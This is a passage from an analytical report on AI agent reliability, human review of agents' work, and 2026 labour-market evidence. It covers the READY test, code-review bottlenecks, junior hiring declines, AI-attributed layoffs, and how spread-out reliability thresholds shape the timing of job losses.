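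A firm that reruns its own test cases after each update would notice a sudden jump in the success rate. If one release raises the success rate on invoice disputes from 20% to 95%, the firm will have little use for the economy-wide average, except as a clue to how many other firms may soon see the same jump. The number of such firms would affect the timing of job losses.

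## What companies do with agents that are not reliable enough

Many firms already use agents that fall short of their reliability thresholds, but they give the agents narrow duties and have people check the results. Some people complain that verifying AI's work defeats the purpose of using it. *AI's Reliability Gap* reports that this complaint was counted under unreliability, the worry mentioned most often when Anthropic surveyed 81,000 people around the world in December 2025.

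### Short runs and limited powers

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 people who build them (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Of those surveyed, 86 had an agent in full or pilot use, and 60 of these reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. Of the 60, 68% said ten at most, including 47% who said fewer than five.

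The 68% figure is based on only 60 answers, so it has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Many respondents probably came from the researchers' own professional networks. The survey is also more than a year old, and some of the teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer ones have since replaced. It is better evidence of how firms cope with unreliability than of how many steps they let agents take today.

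Short runs help because errors have less time to build up. An agent that is 99% accurate per step completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, and a person who checks its work at that point can catch any mistakes before they affect later steps.

Firms also restrict what agents can do. In 16 of the 20 cases studied through interviews, the team had fixed the order of the steps in advance. One system that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's cover, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. The agent has discretion only within each step. Another agent investigates software faults but can't change the live system, so it writes a report and an engineer decides what to do. About half of the surveyed systems served the firm's own employees, who can catch a mistake before it reaches a customer. These restrictions raise the success rate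 in the threshold formula and also lower the failure cost.

Such agents can still save labour. Among the builders, 72% said they wanted to reduce the hours people spend on tasks, and teams said in interviews that agents taking several minutes were still about ten times faster than people.

Newer evidence comes mostly from software development, where organizations disagree about whether people should check AI's work. StrongDM, a software company, forbids people to review the code its agents write, while the Debian project requires a person to review every change (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*).

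### Choosing which cases to check

A firm can save more labour if it checks only the work that is likely to be wrong. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a second AI model rate each answer. These teams send the low-rated answers to experts and spot-check the rest.

Researchers at Scale AI have turned this practice into a test called READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, start with past cases whose correct answers they know. The agent answers each case and states how confident it is. The firm accepts answers at or above a cut-off and sends the others to a person. The share of final results that are correct is

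c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the firm accepts unchecked, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest. A higher cut-off sends more work to people and usually raises a.

READY uses half of the cases to find the cut-off that meets a reliability target at the lowest cost. If every review costs the same, this is the cut-off that requires the fewest reviews. It then applies the same cut-off to the other half. The agent passes only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the combined success rate reaches the target.

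The second half matters because a cut-off tuned to one set of cases partly fits the peculiarities of those cases. Only 46% of the cut-offs passed on the new cases when the researchers aimed exactly at the target, compared with 95% when they aimed five points higher. One model, GLM-5.2, needed review on only 10.9% of cases and reached 76.2% against a target of 76%, but it still failed because, with 375 cases, its true rate could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%.

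The trial task was to audit hospital records. An agent might have to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, or report that the data were missing or medically ambiguous. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 systems on 750 cases. Without human review, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. For the two to pass at a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

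Sonnet 5 needed less review mainly because its confidence ratings separated successes from failures better than GPT-5.4's did (discrimination of 0.68 versus 0.60). Across the 16 systems, discrimination was almost unrelated to accuracy (correlation of −0.12). A firm that chose a system by its average score would therefore learn little about how well the system could identify which of its own work needed review.

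The exact percentages are less dependable than the general result. A firm can set the cut-off only at confidence levels the agent gives, so the share of cases needing review changes in jumps. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3, and its confidence scores better separated right answers from wrong ones. But it needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable cut-off overshot the target.

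A cruder rule also did about as well. The researchers sent a person every "missing" or "ambiguous" verdict, along with the least confident yes and no answers. On average, this meant reviewing 48.9% of cases, compared with 53% when using confidence alone, because the "missing" and "ambiguous" verdicts were wrong much more often. Knowing which kinds of work an agent gets wrong can be as useful to a firm as the agent's confidence ratings.

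### Why higher targets need so much review

The share of cases that people must review rises quickly with the target.

| Reliability target | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.8% | 12.0% | 12.5% (did not pass) |
| 76% | 22.4% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 80% | 37.9% | 41.6% | 59.2% |
| 85% | over 90% | over 90% | over 90% |

The last row shows agents saving almost no labour at an 85% reliability target, mostly because of an assumption about human reviewers. No clinician reviewed any cases in the study. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which also limits the combined system to about 90%. Because they aimed five points above the target, a target of 85% required 90% on the first half of the cases, which only near-total review could deliver. Without this safety margin, Sonnet 5 reached 85% on the second half with people reviewing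 29.6% of cases, and GPT-5.4 reached it with people reviewing 59.2%.

The share of cases people had to review depends heavily on how accurate they are assumed to be. Averaged over all systems and targets, it was 39% if they were always right, 53% if they were right 90% of the time, and 76% if they were right 80% of the time. The average also rose from 53% to 70% when the researchers used a stricter definition of success that also failed audits with a serious fault in procedure.

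With Sonnet 5 at the 76% target, the combined system got 85.6% of the second half right, compared with an assumed 90% if people had reviewed everything. Per hundred cases, an employer would avoid about 70 reviews and accept between four and five more errors. If the agent costs little to run, this is worthwhile as long as an extra error costs less than about 16 reviews. About one in six of the unchecked verdicts would be wrong, which might be acceptable for an internal quality audit but hardly for a decision about treatment.

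Scale AI sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in persuading firms that ordinary benchmark scores aren't enough. The test also used old records, and future patients may differ from the ones in them. Its figures show how much review a policy would have needed on those cases, but they don't show how the policy works in a hospital.

### More code, but few more releases

Software development shows what happens when AI speeds up one stage of work and people still do the others. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier. Commits, the bundles of changes that developers save, rose by 180% with all generations of tools combined. The number of projects each developer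 worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks such as reviewing changes and launching products. They fit a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. This is close to zero, where the two would be useful only in fixed proportions and more code would achieve nothing without more human effort.

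Developers propose changes to a project in a pull request, which others can review before accepting it. The model assumes that people are the bottleneck, but nobody timed their reviews. The results at each stage suggest that review by colleagues explains only part of the gap.

| Increase after adopting the tool | Autocomplete | Interactive coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
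| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Nearly all of the gain from autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, disappears before anyone opens a pull request. Most of the gain from interactive agents also disappears before that point, and some disappears afterwards. Waiting for colleagues to review code can directly explain only the later loss. Developers' checks on their own code may explain part of the earlier loss, but so may wordier code, abandoned experiments and time spent deciding what to build.

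Comparing 180% with 30% also makes the gap look wider than it is. The 180% rise in commits includes those by agents that work in the background, while the 30% rise in releases excludes these agents because they can't publish a release themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140%. A release can also contain any number of changes, so a team that does twice as much work may still publish once a month.

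More software is reaching the public, but people don't seem to use more of it. About 100,000 new iPhone apps came out in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the 2025 surge, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Poor quality could explain this, but so could users' limited time and the difficulty of finding new apps. Demirer and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

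### Where the checking goes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told engineers to use AI to double their accepted pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers and found that by April 2026, output per person had nearly doubled and AI wrote about 90% of the changes.

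The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months, automated reviewers covered more changes than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before or make more fixes after accepting them. The company seems to have greatly reduced human checking without an obvious loss of quality. But those measures include only faults that somebody noticed, and a poor design may cause no trouble until developers try to extend it years later. He and his colleagues also consider the firm unusually favourable to AI because it did not limit developers' spending on the tools.

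In other settings, the extra work fell on experienced people. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, 2025) found that core developers of open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code after GitHub's Copilot assistant arrived and wrote 19% less of their own. Less experienced contributors produced most of the added code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 61% of reviewers described low-effort AI contributions from newcomers as a problem, and 26% called them a major one. Writing code faster also doesn't seem to free much time for checking it. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84% of frequent AI users reported that AI had not reduced the time they spent on reviews.

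The way developers review code is changing as well. In July and August 2026, Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who answered questions about how reviewing had changed, 71% agreed that they now focus more on things like design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem. AI reviewers can clear up small faults first, but developers who used them found it no easier to keep up with the volume.

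Half of the respondents also found review less useful for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed. That lends some support to Catalini and colleagues' concern that firms will run short of experienced reviewers. These are the opinions of the 9% of invited developers who responded, so people with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

### When reviewers stop looking closely

Human review makes an unreliable agent usable only if the reviewers find its mistakes. Developers told Newman and colleagues that the growing burden of review can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. The approvals without comment that He and colleagues counted could have the same cause, or the changes may have needed none.

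*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that people on public GitHub projects accepted agents' changes faster than human ones, and more often without review. But the share of agents' changes that nobody reviewed fell steadily over the period, so lapses in review aren't inevitable.

A better agent can make careful review harder to sustain. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything unread will also be right 98% of the time. Her manager may not notice that she isn't reading the work until one of the agent's errors causes serious harm. Chatrath and colleagues cite a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. They also cite research arguing that compulsory human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers can't do the checking.

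For each system and target, READY calculates the lowest reviewer success rate at which the system and its reviewers together would still pass. At the 76% target, this rate was 68% for Sonnet 5, about 80% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A firm could measure its own reviewers' success rate by slipping cases with known answers into their queue. Luna would leave much less room for reviewer error than Sonnet 5, so a single tired team could put the firm below the target.

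### Staff time saved, and staff brought back

Breast cancer screening provides some of the best evidence that AI can save skilled labour while people stay involved. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, AI software scored the risk in each image, and only one radiologist read most of the lower-risk ones. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

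Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, which means that nearly nine in ten images had one reader instead of two. A radiologist still looked at every image, so AI could replace much of the second reading without being reliable enough to work alone. The researchers counted the missed cancers instead of assuming a success rate for the reviewers. However, the software only reads images, which is far less than an agent does when it handles a whole case.

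In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI customer service assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two thirds of the total and, by its own estimate, the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna started recruiting people so that customers could always reach a person. It kept using the assistant, and by November 2025 it put the assistant's work at the equivalent of 853 full-time staff. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many customers got a correct answer.

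In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in customer service after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union objected that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August, the bank withdrew all 45 cuts and admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs. The cuts were tiny for a bank of that size, but the case shows that a firm can decide to dismiss people because it has overestimated how much work an agent saves.

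### When checking leaves fewer jobs

Having staff review an agent's work saves time when checking is much quicker than doing the work, or when most of the work needs no check. If a clinician has to reread a whole patient record to confirm the agent's verdict, checking takes about as long as doing the audit, so the firm saves time only on the cases nobody checks.

Whether the amount of work grows as it gets cheaper matters just as much. Cheaper image reading doesn't increase the number of women due for screening, so radiologists work fewer hours when each woman's images need less reading. But companies tend to produce more code when it gets cheaper to write.

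Suppose a developer spends 32 hours a week writing software and 8 reviewing it. (The typical respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey reviewed for 6 to 10 hours.) Suppose also that AI halves the time it takes to write a given amount of software but doesn't change the time it takes to review it.

| | Writing | Reviewing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Same amount of software | 16 | 8 | 24 |
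| Twice as much software | 32 | 16 | 48 |

If the firm wants the same amount of software, it needs 40% fewer hours. If it wants twice as much, it needs 20% more hours, and reviewing grows from a fifth of the work to a third. If AI-written code also took 50% longer to review, the firm would need 30% fewer hours for the same amount of software and 40% more for twice as much.

The hours in the table aren't interchangeable, though. The added reviewing requires people who can judge a design, while the coding that AI takes over includes much of what junior developers do. A firm could therefore have too many programmers and still lack reviewers.

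## What employment data show by late 2026

If agents are still below the success rates that firms need for unchecked work, employment in occupations exposed to AI should hold fairly steady, with people writing fewer drafts and checking more of them. If agents have passed that threshold for some tasks, employment should fall sharply in the few occupations built around those tasks. But even agents that need review can save labour. A firm that needs slightly fewer hours can leave posts empty, so the first sign of this would be fewer openings for juniors rather than layoffs.

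In the United States in 2026, layoffs are rare, hiring of young people into office jobs exposed to AI is weak, and a few industries have shrunk a lot. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

### Unemployment among new graduates

New graduates are an obvious group to check first, because they tend to do standardised work and firms can hire fewer of them without dismissing anyone. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who have left education and whose highest degree is a bachelor's. Because this group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with summers in the previous four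 years.

They also compared new graduates with older graduates and with young workers who have no degree. New graduates' unemployment did not spike in summer 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to either group. Including people who want a job but aren't actively looking makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

A survey like this can rule out a large jump in unemployment more easily than a small one. Suppose it reached 3,000 of these graduates each summer and 7% were normally unemployed. Comparing one summer with the previous four would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, so it would fail to detect a real one-point rise about half the time. Comparisons with other groups are even less precise because those groups have sampling errors of their own.

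The design could also hide an effect that began before 2026. If AI was already reducing graduate employment in 2023, the earlier summers include some of the losses. If AI also hurts young people without degrees, comparing the two groups understates the harm to graduates. Fairlie and Wu say the pandemic makes it hard to choose a base year, and they present their results as descriptive. Unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees. *Class of 2026*, a report from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, takes this shared rise as evidence that AI is probably not the cause, since graduates' jobs are much more exposed to it.

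### The workforce as a whole

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looks at all workers. On 14 October it reported no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either. In the lab's first analysis, which its researchers described for Brookings, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed since ChatGPT came out.

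Broad measures like these can easily miss losses among a small group. If young people make up a tenth of the workers in exposed jobs and their number falls by a fifth, total employment in those jobs falls by only 2%, which growth among older workers could fully offset.

AI might affect pay instead of employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations where people used AI most. The lowest earners accounted for most of the decline, and top earners showed no significant effect, so the result is weak evidence about well-paid office work.

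### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of American firms that use ADP for payroll and together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure scores and divided them into five groups.

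Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

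The gap in young workers' employment between the occupations most and least exposed to AI comes from hiring. The likelihood of young workers leaving or losing their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Firms can produce a gap this large without dismissing anyone. If they recruited juniors only at 22 and permanently cut their intake by a fifth, they would have a fifth fewer workers aged 22 to 25 within four years, as the existing ones turned 26.

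Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, grouped jobs by industry and state instead of occupation. In the most exposed fifth of these groups, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries remained stable. The main cause was again a drop in hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but that rate is a percentage of a workforce that had shrunk.

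Another Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), follows the graduates themselves into whatever work they find by linking degree records to employment and earnings records (Hill, 2026, *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*). It sorts degree subjects into ten groups by the AI exposure of the jobs their graduates used to enter. Graduates in the most exposed group were 5 percentage points less likely to find work at first, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. More of them took jobs in shops, restaurants and hotels, and fewer went into information and professional services. The gap narrowed as they moved to better jobs but did not close during the period studied.

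This helps reconcile the losses with Fairlie and Wu's result. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed. If the most exposed group makes up a tenth of all graduates, a five-point drop in its employment rate lowers the overall graduate rate by only half a point, well within the margin of error in the example above. Hill notes smaller declines in other exposed subjects, which would add to the total, but the effect could still be too small for the household survey to detect.

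### Interest rates, remote work and education

Occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in other ways. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic then cut back. Remote work may also have made employers less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that are similar in the relevant factor. The table shows how far employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged growth in the least exposed fifth. It uses a slightly different sample of firms, which goes back to 2018.

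| Factor taken into account | Gap in growth, percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this test. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 rate rises on office work. Using another method, Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment.

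Other sources more strongly support remote work as a cause of weak junior hiring. The economist David Deming told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and that he thinks remote work is a more likely cause than AI. The same report cites a New York Fed analysis that found companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence linking unemployment in 2026 to remote work.

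Adjusting for education shrinks the gap the most, by about half. Something other than AI may have hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But the part of the gap linked to education could also be an effect of AI, because language models are good at the textbook knowledge that degrees teach. In that case, comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

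The timing is also ambiguous. A research review for Brookings describes studies that date the fall in job postings in exposed occupations to 2022, before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then declined. But by November 2022, those occupations were roughly back to their earlier position relative to others. If the decline had only been the end of a boom, it should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years.

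ADP's clients may also differ from other employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The results are much closer for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. Most of the difference comes from education, health care and public administration, and part of it may reflect a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. The payroll figures are therefore more trustworthy for typical office industries than for the economy as a whole.

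Given these results, AI has probably reduced hiring of young office workers, but it could account for half or less of the 19% shortfall.

### More than a million missing jobs

A November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, counts about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in America across all ages. That is 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers write that the shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer workers rather than from layoffs.

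White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The estimate of about 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs also includes 800,000 that would have been added if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, so it depends partly on how fast white-collar work would have grown without AI. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the shortfall.

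In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed. Human resources executives gave researchers a similar account, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). They said AI's effect is clearest where firms merge roles or avoid hiring for work that AI can largely automate.

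Firms may cut hiring before agents are reliable enough to justify it. In late 2025, a Goldman Sachs analyst found that companies discussing AI in connection with their workforce were cutting back disproportionately on hiring, and described some of this as pre-emptive, as reported by Fortune (2025). A firm that leaves a junior post empty because it expects agents to improve can still fill it later if they don't. Dismissing an experienced employee is harder to reverse, as Commonwealth Bank discovered. A drop in hiring is therefore evidence of what firms expect from AI as well as what it can already do.

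### Layoffs attributed to AI

*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts about 1,200 corporate layoffs attributed to AI in October 2026 and 208,000 since May 2023, an average of about 5,000 a month. That average is about 0.3% of the 1.6 million layoffs American employers made in September. Goldman's 2025 analysis put the share just above 15%, but it counted only layoffs that companies discussed when reporting their third-quarter earnings.

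The count of job cuts attributed to AI could be too high or too low. A firm that hired too many people may attribute its cuts to AI because that sounds more modern than admitting a mistake. Fairlie and Wu quote the technology investor Marc Andreessen, who calls AI a convenient scapegoat and argues that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. Other firms may call AI-related cuts restructuring to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out jobs that firms never filled, which seem to make up the larger part of the change.

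Wilkins lists marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology among the fields that AI has hurt, and Goldman Sachs added finance, telecommunications and administrative services in an October memo. Call centre employment is 39% below its earlier trend in the United States, 33% below in Canada and 27% below in Germany, according to Webull's *Goldman Sachs Sounds New AI Jobs Alarm*. Similar shortfalls in three countries make a purely American cause unlikely, though companies could have moved some of this work abroad. Goldman finds only a modest net drag on the American labour market as a whole, because employment is rising in jobs where AI helps people rather than replacing them.

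### A delayed wave?

*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefit were averaging 195,000 a week by November, the lowest on record, despite fears of mass layoffs at the start of the year. Goldman's economists expect this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year before AI starts to displace more people. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs to AI over the whole transition.

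They expect a delay because of how firms behaved in the past. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and secretaries, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. Briggs found that automation disrupts employment little in a healthy economy but much more in a slowdown. Goldman doesn't forecast a recession in 2027.

This explanation for the delay doesn't depend on reliability. If firms keep staff they no longer need until a recession forces them to cut, employment could hold steady even after agents pass the threshold in the cost formula. Low layoffs would then be weak evidence that agents can't yet do the work. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg cites, lists other reasons a manager might keep people, including loyalty and having someone to share the blame.

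Narayanan's view, also in Lichtenberg's article, is closer to the reliability argument. He compares work to a sandwich in which the filling, the core tasks, is shrinking while the bun, supervision and verification, is growing. Researchers would need to know how employees spend their day to distinguish this from Goldman's account, but payroll records show only who is employed and what they earn.

### Did jobs with cheap errors weaken first?

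If reliability decides which jobs AI takes over, employment should weaken first in jobs where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. Goldman's list partly fits this prediction. Most customer service mistakes lead to no more than a refund or a second call, clients can see at a glance whether an advertisement looks right, and programmers can run tests on their code. But employment in management consulting has also fallen below trend, and bad advice to a company can be both expensive and hard to recognise. The list also consists of work that language models are good at, so their ability alone might explain the pattern.

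Code is easy to test and software developers use AI heavily, yet their share of American employment has risen over the past year (Berger 2026, *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*). The number of programmers can grow even as openings for junior programmers fall, especially if cheaper code leads firms to want more of it.

The closest evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people hand tasks over to the AI from those where they work on tasks with it. Occupations one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing tasks over had about 10% lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4% lower among those aged 26 to 30, with no clear effect for workers over 40. Where people mostly worked with the AI, employment was flat or rising, and experienced workers did best.

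People are more likely to hand over a whole task if they trust the result or can discard it with little loss, so this measure may partly reflect reliability. It is only an indirect test, because a conversation doesn't show who checks the answer afterwards or what happens if it is wrong.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations that rely on written, teachable knowledge with those that rely on experience. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in the first group, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in the second. They suggest that AI may be taking over the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that used to justify hiring beginners. But they don't measure how easy the tasks are to check or how serious errors would be. The result for young workers is also no longer statistically significant once they control for education.

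A direct test would compare occupations that are equally exposed but differ in how serious errors are and how long work takes to check. The risk ratings in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* could supply part of the data. Tucker, Fairlie and Wu and *Graduating into Disruption* use overall exposure scores, which group these occupations together. If employment fell by 20% in the half of exposed jobs where errors matter little and stayed the same in the other half, a study using such scores would report a 10% fall across all exposed jobs.

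## Whether job losses would be held back or come suddenly

Steady improvement in AI leads to sudden job losses only if many tasks reach their reliability thresholds at about the same time.

### How far apart the thresholds are

Suppose that agents' failure rate halves every 2.5 years, which is about the pace in the MIT study of office tasks. Firms will automate some tasks when the failure rate falls to 8%, and others only when it reaches some lower rate. The time between the two events is

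2.5 years × log₂(8% ÷ lower rate)

| Failure rates that firms tolerate | Time from first to last task if failures halve every 2.5 years | If failures halve every 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8% to 7% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 8% to 2% | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 8% to 0.1% | 16 years | 8 years |

The pace in the last column is close to the one in OpenAI's figures for its own research work. Doubling the pace halves every wait, but the wait in the bottom row is still more than 30 times as long as the one in the top row.

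America has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If AI eliminated all of them evenly over 16 years, about 170,000 would disappear each month, roughly a tenth of the layoffs by American employers in September. If it eliminated them in six months, more than five million would disappear each month. Both figures are extreme because they assume that firms dismiss everyone whose work AI can do, but they show how much monthly losses depend on the period over which the jobs disappear.

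Agents can also reach the same threshold years later on one task than on another. If they now fail 40% of the time at one task and 10% at another, their failure rate on the harder task must halve twice, which would take five years, to fall to 10%.

Even a single task can be automated in two stages. In the earlier example where an error costs $1,000, the firm brings in an agent with a human reviewer once the agent's failure rate falls to 37%, and drops the reviewer once it falls to 1.8%. At the slower pace of improvement, the second stage comes about 11 years after the first.

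### What brings thresholds together and what spreads them

Under the cost formula, some thresholds are close together even when the costs of an error differ widely. In the same example, the firm tolerates a failure rate equal to its staff's own error rate of 2% plus $48 divided by the cost of an error. That comes to 6.8% when an error costs $1,000, 2.5% when it costs $10,000 and just over 2% when it costs $1 million. Agents would take 3.6 years to get from the $1,000 threshold to the $10,000 one, but only nine months more to reach the $1 million one. If staff made errors equally often at every task, high-stakes tasks would become automatable at almost the same time.

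Staff error rates vary widely, from 0.5% to about 30% in the record-keeping studies described earlier. If firms required agents to match their staff exactly, that range alone would mean agents qualified for the last tasks almost 15 years after the first. Liability makes the required reliability vary even more where insurers cover people's mistakes but not an agent's.

In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh describe several forces that could make firms automate together. One is shared software, which costs each user less as more people use it. In their example, a firm spends $500,000 adapting an AI system to do its analysts' work. With running costs and an allowance for risk included, the system costs less than the analysts only if it replaces more than eight of them. If a supplier sells one system to a whole industry, even a small firm can save money by using it.

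A regulator can have a similar effect by approving an AI tool for diagnosis, which lowers the legal risk for every hospital in the country at once. Banerjee and Singh expect a burst of adoption to follow. Firms that are unsure what to do may also copy their competitors.

They also list reasons firms would automate at different times. Professional licences restrict what AI may do in medicine, law and accounting, and labour protections and AI rules differ between countries. Within a regulated industry, they expect firms to automate back-office paperwork before decisions about patients or clients.

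Firms that use the same software may still reorganise at different times. A new model can raise the success rate of every customer's agent on the same day, but it gives a reason to reorganise only to customers for whom the old rate was too low and the new one is high enough. The others were either using the agent already or still can't use it.

### Why one firm's sudden switch need not be the economy's

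Banerjee and Singh derive sudden replacement from a simple comparison. Each worker and each AI system has a cost, which includes an allowance for risk. If a firm moves a share δ of a task from a worker to AI, its total cost changes by

δ × (cost of AI − cost of worker)

If AI is cheaper than a worker, moving any share of a task to it saves money, and moving the whole task saves the most. If AI is more expensive, the firm should move nothing. A tiny change in cost that makes AI the cheaper option therefore takes the firm from no automation to full automation. In their example, an analyst costs $101,500 a year and the AI about $41,000 when it replaces all 256 analysts, so the firm should replace them all.

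The jump comes from Banerjee and Singh's assumption that costs are proportional. They acknowledge that replacement may be gradual if this assumption doesn't hold or if the firm faces other constraints. Their model also treats each task separately, leaves out workers' resistance and takes wages as given. They describe its all-or-nothing results as benchmark tendencies, not literal descriptions of firms, and they don't try to forecast the labour market.

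Even if each firm switches to AI suddenly, as the model predicts, adoption across the economy might still be gradual. If 160 firms each switch overnight, on dates spread evenly over 16 years, ten firms switch every year. The bursts of adoption that the paper predicts would appear in national figures only if many firms switched at about the same time.

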